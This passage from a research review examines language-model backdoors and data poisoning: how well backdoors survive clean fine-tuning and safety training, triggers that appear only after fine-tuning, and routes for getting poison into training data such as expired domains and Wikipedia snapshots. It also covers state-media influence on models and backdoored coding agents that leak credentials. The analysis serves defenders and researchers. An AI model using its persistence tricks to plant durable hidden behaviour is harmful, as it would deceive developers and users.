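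Kurita and colleagues also changed one fine-tuning setting at a time for a stronger version of the attack. Raising the learning rate cut the success rate from 100% to 65.0%. Using smaller batches lowered it to 99.7%, and using plain gradient descent left it at 100%. They suggest that fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down could be an effective defence.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

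The product of gradients that explains how a poison affects new questions also explains how clean data affects a backdoor. Here, one gradient is for a clean example and the other is for the planted answer to a triggered prompt. A training step on the clean example weakens the backdoor if the product is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and barely changes it if the product is close to zero. Kurita and colleagues point out that a rare trigger word seldom appears in the clean data, so the weights that represent it hardly change. Fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor triggered by a common word.

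Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts usually changes a backdoored model's response to triggered prompts at least slightly, because the two kinds of prompt have a lot in common. For example, a prankster might train a model not to answer in prose when asked about lighthouses. If a developer then fine-tunes that model on prose answers about harbours, it also becomes slightly more likely to answer in prose about lighthouses. Training on tax questions would probably have less effect. Each training step makes only a small change, but the changes add up over a long run, and a higher learning rate makes each one larger.

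Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured a version of this product in three backdoored coding agents. It was negative in all three, so clean training was expected to weaken the backdoors, and it did. They also compared models in which the product was close to zero but the planted response had different probabilities. After the same clean fine-tuning, the ASR ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. An ASR of 100% at release is therefore weak evidence of how long a backdoor will last, because a model can produce the planted response every time whether that response is slightly or much more probable than the alternatives. However, the product describes only one small training step, and the gradients change as training goes on.

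### More training on the same task or a different one

Three studies tested how much of a backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained Google's FLAN-T5 models to give a fixed label when they saw a rewritten task instruction. They poisoned a model on one of four classification tasks, then trained it further on one of the other three.

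In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made small models refuse to classify movie reviews. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and after that on code and maths with some clean reviews mixed in. Zhan and colleagues backdoored coding agents so that they sent the user's credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The developer in their experiment then used supervised fine-tuning on successful coding sessions, followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

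| Backdoored model | Further clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, FLAN-T5 | A different classification task | 88–100% | 74–100% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | The poisoned task | 100% | 91% |
| | Then code and maths | 91% | 15% |
| Cui and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | The poisoned task | 100% | 77% |
| | Then code and maths | 77% | 29% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | The poisoned task | 100% | 4% |
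| | Then code and maths | 4% | 17% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B agent | 3,000 SFT updates | 100% | 8% |
| | Then 150 GRPO steps | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30B agent | 3,000 SFT updates | 100% | 7% |
| | Then 150 GRPO steps | 7% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B agent | 3,000 SFT updates | 100% | 20% |
| | Then 150 GRPO steps | 20% | 20% |
| | Or 3,100 more SFT updates on the same data | 20% | 17% |
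| | Then 3,100 SFT updates on new data | 17% | 2% |

Xu and colleagues report that further training did not significantly reduce the attack success rate. This holds for eight of their twelve combinations, in which the rate fell by three points or less, but the rate for the movie-review backdoor fell by 20 points after training on hate-speech detection. They also suggest that RLHF may reduce such backdoors, because a Llama 2 chat model was harder to poison than the base model. But the chat model had been through RLHF before they poisoned it, so the result doesn't show that RLHF can remove an existing backdoor.

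In Cui and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on clean examples of the poisoned task almost erased the backdoor from one model but barely affected it in another. Such examples should be among the best data for removing a backdoor, since they teach the right answer to nearly the same prompts. The table gives results for a trigger chosen to be easy to learn. With an arbitrary trigger, the ASR after the first stage was 70% in the smallest model, 4% in the Llama and 0% in the larger Qwen, though that Qwen had started at only 46%. One ASR in the table also rises from 4% to 17%, so a single low result is not enough to conclude that the backdoor has gone.

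For the 7B agent, new data worked much better than more passes over the old data. But the new data came from sessions in which the agent had failed its task, so it is unclear whether the data helped because it was new. Zhan and colleagues didn't check whether this extra training harmed the agent's ordinary abilities.

The choice of data also mattered in an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the coding sessions differently and allowed some overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's. After the same SFT procedure, the 3B agent had an ASR of 49%, compared with 8% in the main experiment. Both the attacker's and the developer's training examples differed between the two versions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of either.

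GRPO seems to have had little effect on the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* had a similar result, and the pretraining backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents also changed little at this stage. But Zhan and colleagues' learning rate for GRPO was at most a hundredth of the SFT rate, and they ran a twentieth as many updates, so the learning rate summed over all updates was at least 2,000 times smaller. These results are good evidence about reinforcement learning as developers often run it, but they don't show that a backdoor would survive reinforcement learning that changed the weights as much as SFT does.

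GRPO occasionally made a backdoor stronger. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 7B agent's attack success rate rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a session. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether it would happen again in another run.

The 30B agent is a less realistic threat than its attack success rate suggests. Planting the backdoor cut the number of software problems it could solve from 101 out of 300 to 20, so a developer who compared it with the original model would probably notice the drop.

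### Safety training

Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, usually without aiming to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such training removes backdoors from Claude models. One backdoor made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the other made it repeat a hostile sentence. The researchers tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same goals, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour.

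Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Larger models kept their backdoors better, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, not SFT.

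Several researchers have since failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety SFT, mostly with smaller models and fewer poisoned examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a closer replication with three backdoored versions of Llama-3.3-70B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. All five models repeated the hostile sentence every time the trigger appeared. LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70B models but failed to remove it from the other four models.

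The researchers then tried fine-tuning the models to answer like a pirate. This stopped the backdoor in all three 70B models and mostly stopped it in one of the 8B models. They suspect that a new way of speaking spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, whereas a model that already gives helpful answers has little to learn from more of them. When they trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor also disappeared and later returned as training continued.

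None of the methods tested removed the backdoor from the second 8B model without badly damaging it. Fine-tuning all its weights worked better than LoRA. At a higher learning rate, full fine-tuning on pirate answers cut the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model also lost more than a fifth of its score on a maths test. Even the successful removals considerably lowered scores on general benchmarks.

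These results don't support the idea that larger models keep backdoors better, at least under SFT. They are only weak evidence for the reverse, because the five models also differed in how the researchers planted the backdoor. One of those choices made backdoors more durable in *Sleeper Agents* but less durable in the replication. A developer therefore can't infer from the original study how well safety training will work on a different backdoored model.

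Safety training clearly did work in at least one case. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues built backdoors that, according to Pallakonda and colleagues, respond to news headlines from after the end of the model's training data. The researchers who replicated *Sleeper Agents* fine-tuned one of these models on ordinary helpful answers, which removed the backdoor with little loss of ability. The same training also removed the backdoors from two models made by other people, so the kind of trigger may not be the reason it worked. Still, a trigger that covers a broad range of ordinary text may be easier to erase, because more of the clean data resembles it.

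### Learning rate, LoRA and protected skills

A higher learning rate also removed backdoors in large modern models, and a few large updates were more effective than many small ones. Pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a Llama 3 model with several backdoors to ignore one known trigger also weakened the backdoors with other triggers, and that this effect grew with the learning rate.

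LoRA is generally worse than full fine-tuning at removing an inherited backdoor. The usual explanation is that it trains too few weights. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the main problem is the small size and poor direction of its changes. If $W$ is a layer's original weights, LoRA replaces them with $W + s\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the learned change and $s$ a fixed scale. Let $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the most that $W$ and $\Delta W$ can stretch any input. For a simplified classifier with one layer, Luong and Chen prove that the correct label beats the planted one on a triggered input if

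$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the original weights favour the planted label, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ how strongly the learned change favours the correct one on clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ how far the trigger can disturb that change. The result requires $\rho_{\text{cl}} > \rho_{\text{tr}}$. In BERT and a similar model, $\sigma_\Delta$ was far smaller than $\sigma_W$, so ordinary LoRA rarely reached the threshold. Falling short of the threshold doesn't prove that a backdoor survives, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

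The experiments also suggest why the changes are small. One poisoned BERT model classified 86% of texts correctly on the downstream task before any fine-tuning. When a downloaded model is already good at the developer's task, clean training tends to change it little, which helps the backdoor survive.

An attacker who plans for later fine-tuning can make a backdoor considerably more durable than most of those described here. Cui and colleagues tested one such backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training the model further on code and maths. After ordinary training, the attack success rate was 67%. It was 100% when they mixed in clean examples of the original task or froze part of the model, which are both methods developers use to protect a model's earlier skills. The partly frozen model scored 9.8% on a coding test, compared with about 46% for the other two methods, so freezing preserved the backdoor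 partly by limiting what the model could learn.

### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

Further training can also bring out a behaviour that tests of the downloaded model would miss. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared models of up to 3 billion parameters that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was mentioning a brand. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B mentioned the brand in 0.3% of answers. A model without the planted behaviour stayed at or below 0.1% throughout. The table gives the rate after fine-tuning on three public datasets. Unless noted otherwise, the user trained all the weights for 2,000 steps with AdamW and a steadily decreasing learning rate.

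| Recipe | Medical questions | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Adafactor, another optimizer | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Learning rate that first rises, then falls steadily | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |

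The table shows that the attack is less robust to the user's choices than Gloaguen and colleagues claim. The behaviour lasted through longer training and appeared with several datasets, but doubling the learning rate nearly eliminated it. DPO on a public preference dataset produced it in 12.0% of answers, with large variation between runs. An attacker who expected many downloads could still succeed against users whose recipes were close to the default.

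A fourth dataset, of general instructions, didn't bring out the brand at all, but it did activate a different planted behaviour, compliance with harmful requests. In Llama-3.2-3B, the backdoored model's compliance rose from 3.1% to 55.5%, while the ordinary model's rose from 4.4% to 11.0%. The comparison is needed because fine-tuning can raise compliance even without a backdoor. For example, fine-tuning on code alone raised the ordinary model's compliance to 42.7%.

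In *All-in-One* (2026), the difference between datasets was even larger, although that attack wasn't designed to respond to fine-tuning. After 400 steps of full fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, Llama-3.1-8B showed one planted behaviour 69% of the time and another 95% of the time. After 400 steps on programming examples, it showed neither. Developers therefore need to test both the downloaded model and their fine-tuned version, and a clean result after fine-tuning on one dataset doesn't show that the same download will be clean after fine-tuning on another.

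### Survival in one model's descendants

Suppose 500 developers fine-tune the prankster's Llama model and 450 of the resulting models still rhyme about lighthouses. That would be strong evidence that the backdoor survives many fine-tuning recipes. It wouldn't show whether the lighthouse file would plant the backdoor in a Qwen model, because all 500 models started from the same poisoned Llama weights.

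Some of these attacks produce nothing that can be carried over to another model family. The dormant behaviour in Gloaguen and colleagues' attack depends on how the attacker prepared one model's weights, and a model with a different architecture can't load those weights. Repeating such an attack on a second family would be method transfer.

Cui and colleagues' easily learned backdoor initially worked equally well in several models but lasted much longer in some than in others.

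## Evidence from the public web and the model supply chain

Researchers choose the victim model in an experiment, but someone who posts poisoned text on the open web can't control who trains on it. If the lighthouse prankster posted rhymes on a thousand forum pages, one developer might discard them as low-quality text, another might never crawl the forum, and a third might train on all of them. For the attack to work, the rhymes must get past filters the prankster doesn't know and affect models whose architecture and training recipe are also unknown to the prankster.

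Developers can filter their training data very differently. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual model whose developers drop pages from domains linked to Russian state propaganda and filter Russian-language text by topic. An article they remove could still end up in other companies' training data.

### Getting text into a training set

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways an attacker could alter such data.

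Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. An attacker can poison such a dataset by buying expired domains on the list and serving different images from them. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60. Researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

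The other method works on Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it even if moderators later revert the edit. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed edit to the English Wikipedia would get into the snapshot at least 6.5% of the time. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. At 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot, the number of documents that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' models. Wikipedia's edit limits and bans would probably stop anyone attempting this many edits, and developers' filters might remove some of the poisoned articles that got through.

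Everyone who downloads the same snapshot gets the same poisons, so an attack of this kind would amount to a large fixed-data transfer experiment. Carlini and colleagues, however, tested poisoned images on only one image-text model, which they trained privately. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified the chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers didn't train a language model or compare victim models. Their work is strong evidence that one poison can reach many developers, but it doesn't show how many of the resulting models would respond to it.

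They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. In one dataset, they found a single domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found no such domains in LAION-400M. The search covered only images, so it provides little evidence about text.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites have no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

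NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, followed up in March 2025 by testing ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Some organisations took this to mean that the network had poisoned the models. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots.

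NewsGuard's figure can't show that, because a chatbot can pick up a false claim in two ways. Many chatbots search the web before answering and add what they find to the prompt. A false page can then change the answer without changing the model's weights, and the effect stops when the page drops out of the search results. If the page was in the training data, its effect is in the weights, so the chatbot may repeat the claim with search switched off, even if the page no longer exists.

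If several companies' chatbots repeat the same false claim, that is not by itself evidence that a poison transferred between their models. One web page can mislead five chatbots that have nothing in common except that they read the same search results, and this involves no poison.

### Thin search results as an explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that the chatbots' answers reflect a shortage of good sources rather than successful grooming. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

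In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers did both, using a Pravda link to back up the false claim. All the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions, many about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and none in response to questions about well-known claims that mainstream media had already debunked. The researchers call such narrow topics data voids. A chatbot that searches for one may find little besides the Pravda page.

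The differences between chatbots also suggest that the citations came from search. Copilot produced 28 of them, Grok-2 the other six, and ChatGPT-4o and Gemini none. Microsoft's Copilot by then ran on GPT-4o, the same OpenAI model that ChatGPT used, so the gap between the two probably comes from how each product searches and chooses sources.

But the results don't rule out an effect of training. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims and never cited a Pravda site. It may have relied on other pages, guessed, or learned the claims in training. The concentration on obscure topics doesn't rule out training either, because a poison in the training data should also work best where little clean text contradicts it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they can't fully exclude other explanations, such as the chatbots making things up. Asking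 the same questions with search switched off would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Larger audits in 2026

Later audits have examined more answers, and most of their findings also concern search. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested five models on false claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO research centre, examined the sources that four AI search assistants cited on the 2026 Latvian election.

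| Audit | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots on 15 false claims | 33% repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the organisation's claims |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 from each model | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated contested or false claims |
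| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

The percentages don't show that the problem grew between 2025 and 2026. GDI chose topics where it expected the models to do badly, and the NATO study counted citations, which can appear in an answer that rejects the claim.

GDI attributes its result to what the models retrieve when they search. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for planting false material on sites that look credible, so that chatbots that search the web will rely on it. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents it has just looked up. RAG poisoning doesn't require poisoned training data. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also attribute the differences between languages mainly to retrieval, partly because citations of hostile-state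 sources didn't increase as the election approached.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) showed that retrieval can produce this kind of effect without further training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, they gave models state media articles to consult when answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country's articles the models had retrieved.

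### State media in the training data

The evidence of an effect on trained weights is much better for ordinary state media, which governments publish mainly for human readers. Li, Haider and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a collection of web text already filtered for pretraining. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of pages in Uyghur. Among the English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent outlets blocked web crawlers.

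Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese state media from training data to the answers of commercial models. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open training set, they found long passages from state-coordinated articles in 3.1 million documents (1.64%). Only 12% of these documents came from known government or news domains, so a filter that blocks a list of official domains would miss most of them.

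They then gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that both companies had trained on the text, wherever they had found it.

Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on articles scripted by the Chinese government, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and general Chinese web text both had weaker effects. This suggests that the scripted wording mattered, as well as the language and subject.

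The commercial models show a similar slant. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both languages, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. With a language model as judge, GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same tendency. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the core tests on current models. These models still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese, and they completed far more of the state media phrases than the older models did.

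This comes close to showing that one body of public text affected several companies' models, but the evidence for the last step is indirect. Nobody outside the companies can compare GPT-3.5 with a copy trained without state media, and other differences between Chinese and English text could explain part of the gap. Waight and colleagues describe the mechanism as similar to data poisoning but believe the influence so far has been unintentional. If so, the articles aren't poisons, although a government that wanted to plant poisons could learn from their success.

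### Groups that set out to poison AI

Some people now openly try to damage models by posting false text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement in August 2026 that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. One Reddit group created in January 2026 had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

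The group's best-known success was a false story that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely reported his death to users who asked. AdNews reports that the model "absorbed" the story, and quotes a media researcher who calls such attacks "pretty effective". But a search summary draws on pages found when the user asks the question, so the posts could have caused the error without entering any model's training data. The error also seems to have disappeared by August. The episode is evidence that a few coordinated posts can make a search tool give false answers, but not that they changed a model's weights.

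As a training poison, the story would have to compete with far more contradicting text, because any corpus that contained the posts would also contain a vast amount of text about a living President Trump. Developers might also remove the posts as obvious jokes. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire.

### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

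An attacker can also publish a dataset or model and wait for developers to download it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026), Microsoft's account of attacks on the post-training supply chain, warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The poison in a dataset has to transfer to whichever model the developer trains on it, while the poison in a checkpoint has to persist through any further training.

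Laboratory experiments support the warning about what such poisons can do. Hu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues planted harmful commands in agents through training data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the researchers planted a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it. These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but they don't show that criminals are using them. Confirming an attack would require identifying the dataset or checkpoint involved and a developer who had unknowingly used it.

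Criminals have attacked users of coding agents by simpler means. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 someone used a compromised account to plant configuration files in a Microsoft code repository. The files would steal the credentials of a developer who opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or either of two code editors. GitHub disabled 73 repositories in response. The attack threatened users of several companies' products, but it exploited how the tools handle files and didn't depend on what any model had learned.

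### What would confirm a case

Suppose the prankster invents a lighthouse keeper and posts the keeper's life story on many websites. To confirm that the story had poisoned models from two companies, investigators would need to show that both models repeat it with search switched off and that the posts were in both training sets. The companies could check their training data, or outsiders could use Waight and colleagues' method and test whether the models complete distinctive phrases from the posts.

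They would also need a control version of each model trained on clean data. A cheaper check would be to ask versions of the models trained before the posts appeared, though newer versions differ in other ways too. An invented keeper is a better test than a familiar political claim because a model is unlikely to have learned about him elsewhere. Even then, the second model might have learned the story from the first one's answers, if its developer trained it on them.

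No publicly known case meets this standard. The Pravda network may have been aimed at training data, but the audits mostly tested chatbots that could search the web. Chinese state media has left clear traces in the weights of several commercial models, though probably no one intended this. Researchers have also poisoned several GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they submitted the data themselves instead of waiting for a crawler to find it.

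The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Companies rarely publish their training data, and, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Anyone who asked about a lighthouse keeper would see a false story about him, but a backdoor with a secret trigger could be present in several commercial models without any user noticing.

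## What the published comparisons leave untested

No public case shows one poison affecting several companies' models, so nearly everything known about transfer comes from laboratory comparisons. The table shows what the main comparisons varied. "Same" means that the models trained on the same poisoned examples, and "remade" means that the attacker chose new examples for the model. A dash means that the entry is left open and should not be read as "no".

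| Study | Poisons | Families | Largest model | Training stage | Recipes varied | Random seeds | Clean-trained control | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Same | 1 | 13B | Pretraining | Amount of clean data | 3 | No, tests without the trigger | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | From one pool | 2 | GPT-3.5, size unpublished | SFT | Clean data, learning rate, order | 5 | For ordinary skills only | Yes |
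| Zhang and colleagues | Same procedure | 1 | 7B | Pretraining, then SFT and DPO | None | — | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Same procedure | 1 | 4B | Pretraining, then SFT, DPO and GRPO | None | 3, or 1 at low doses | Yes | Yes |
| Bowen and colleagues | Same | 4, plus GPT | 72B | SFT | None | — | No, model before fine-tuning | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Apparently same | 5 | 32B | SFT | LoRA or full, and loss, in three models | 1, or 3 in three models | No | Yes |
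| Muhamed and colleagues, nine victims | Same | 5 | 13B | SFT | None | 20 poison sets instead | No | Yes |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 | Remade | 1 | 1 trillion | SFT | None | Several | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Apparently same | 8 | 32B | DPO | Four alternatives to DPO, in one model | — | Yes | Yes |
| Draganov and colleagues | Same | 5 | GPT-4.1, size unpublished | SFT | Share of poisons, in one model | — | Yes | Yes |
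| Guo and colleagues | Apparently same | 3 | 14B | GRPO | With or without other data | — | Yes | — |
| Li and colleagues | Remade from earlier studies | 2 | 4B | SFT | Base or instruction-trained start | — | No, tests without the trigger | Yes |

### Which models researchers have poisoned

Most of the victim models are Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Mistral models, though Yi appears in four rows and OLMo and GPT in three each. The shortage of recent models may be a bigger gap than the limited variety. Ten of the 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested came out before 2025, as did eight of the nine that Muhamed and colleagues tested.

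Pretraining comparisons stop at 13 billion parameters, and only Souly and colleagues went above 7 billion. *Gaperon* reports planting a harmless backdoor in models of up to 24 billion parameters, but this is only one backdoor in one suite of models.

There is also little evidence on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. A poison might train sub-networks that a differently worded prompt doesn't use. Kimi-K2.5 is one such model, with 32 billion of its trillion parameters active at a time. Two poisons gave it an ASR of 72%, but Muhamed and colleagues had picked those two by testing on Kimi itself. Kimi-Linear-48B, another mixture of experts, learned Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals about as well as ordinary models did. Both models come from the same developer, so these results may not hold for other mixture-of-experts models.

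The published comparisons include almost no tests of models with reasoning turned on. Muhamed and colleagues switched off reasoning for Kimi, and for Qwen3-4B in their coding test, so we can't tell from their results whether long written reasoning before the answer would weaken or strengthen a planted response.

### Recipes and repeated runs

Only a few studies varied both the model family and the fine-tuning recipe. Guo and colleagues trained each of their five models with and without the other data, and the results barely changed. Sanderson and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on Llama and Qwen models but used different poisoning rates.

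Sun and colleagues came closest to fully crossing model families with recipes, using three models and several recipes. When they added LoRA weights only to the attention layers, the mean ASR was 47.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1% for Gemma-2-9B. With full fine-tuning, it was 2.9% for Llama and 9.0% for Gemma. Changing the recipe reversed the order of the two families, as changing the loss did for Qwen and Gemma. But they tested only one model from each family.

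Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Clarke and colleagues all repeated their main experiments at least three times, but they used few model families. Sun and colleagues compared 12 models and repeated the experiment on only three of them.

### Behaviours that are easy to score

A keyword search or a simple statistic can detect most planted behaviours. This is partly deliberate. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first fine-tuning the model for a task. They describe the backdoors they tested as a narrow subset.

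*ToxScreen* compares six poisoning benchmarks, including itself. None plants more than four kinds of behaviour in open-ended text, and only *ToxScreen* varies where the trigger appears in the prompt. Its count of behaviours is crude, because it lists only one for Sun and colleagues, who planted years, animals, places and names. Even so, a benchmark can cover many models and still provide little evidence about backdoors that must carry out several steps correctly.

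Simple scores can also hide what a model has learned. At the higher dose, Li and colleagues' agent backdoor had a 100% ASR in all five models. But without the trigger, Llama-3.2-1B ran the malicious command on 5% of requests and Llama-3.2-3B ran it on all of them. The 1B model had learned a backdoor, while the 3B model had learned to run the command whether or not the trigger was present, which a developer would notice at once.

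### What reviewers say about comparability

Fendley and colleagues complain that the field has few standard metrics across tasks and inconsistent terminology. "Stealthiness", for example, can mean that a poison is hard to detect or that there isn't much of it. They also ask researchers to state what the attacker knows about the victim's task, because reviewers often have to infer it from how the tests were run.

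One classification of 65 papers shows how little attention transfer between models has received. Its eight headings include persistence through fine-tuning (23 papers) and persistence across tasks (20), but not transfer between model families.

Li and colleagues similarly complain in their survey that studies "easily lose comparability" because they differ in scope, in the abilities they give the attacker and in what they measure. Earlier researchers had concluded from one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, that a backdoor with a long trigger resisted further safety training. Li and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor in newer models, then trained them on 50 refusals. The ASR rose from 82% to 88% in the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-3B, a change of only three test prompts, but fell from 56% to 6% in the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B. The earlier researchers might have concluded that safety training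 works if they had used Qwen.

### Why published success rates may be too high or too low

Researchers can usually publish a new attack only if it works. Almost every study in the table reports some failures, such as a dose that was too small or a resistant model. This is reassuring about reporting within papers, but it gives no information about projects that never became papers. The number of such projects is hard to estimate because they leave no record.

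Researchers also make many choices before the runs they publish. Muhamed and colleagues disclose that unreported exploratory experiments roughly doubled their computing. This is normal, but it means the published settings are seldom the first ones tried. Li and colleagues report that LoRA could not plant the agent backdoor in their small models, so they switched to full fine-tuning. If they had described only the final settings, readers would have seen five successes out of five and not known that LoRA had failed.

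Some training choices favour the attacker. Sun and colleagues made six passes through the data so that the poison could have its full effect. In most experiments they also used LoRA with the loss computed only on the answers, the combination that proved easiest to poison.

Selection can make transfer look worse as well as better. If researchers keep settings because those settings did unusually well on Llama, the settings, like tuned poisons, will tend to do less well on a second model, even if that model is no harder to poison.

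Weak poisons lower the measured attack success rate (ASR). In Muhamed and colleagues' refusal backdoor for Llama-3-8B, 82% of randomly chosen poison sets had an ASR of 0%. For their shopping agent, at least half of 750 random pairs of poisons never worked, while the best pair worked 84% of the time. A researcher who tried only one random pair would probably have concluded that two poisons are too few.

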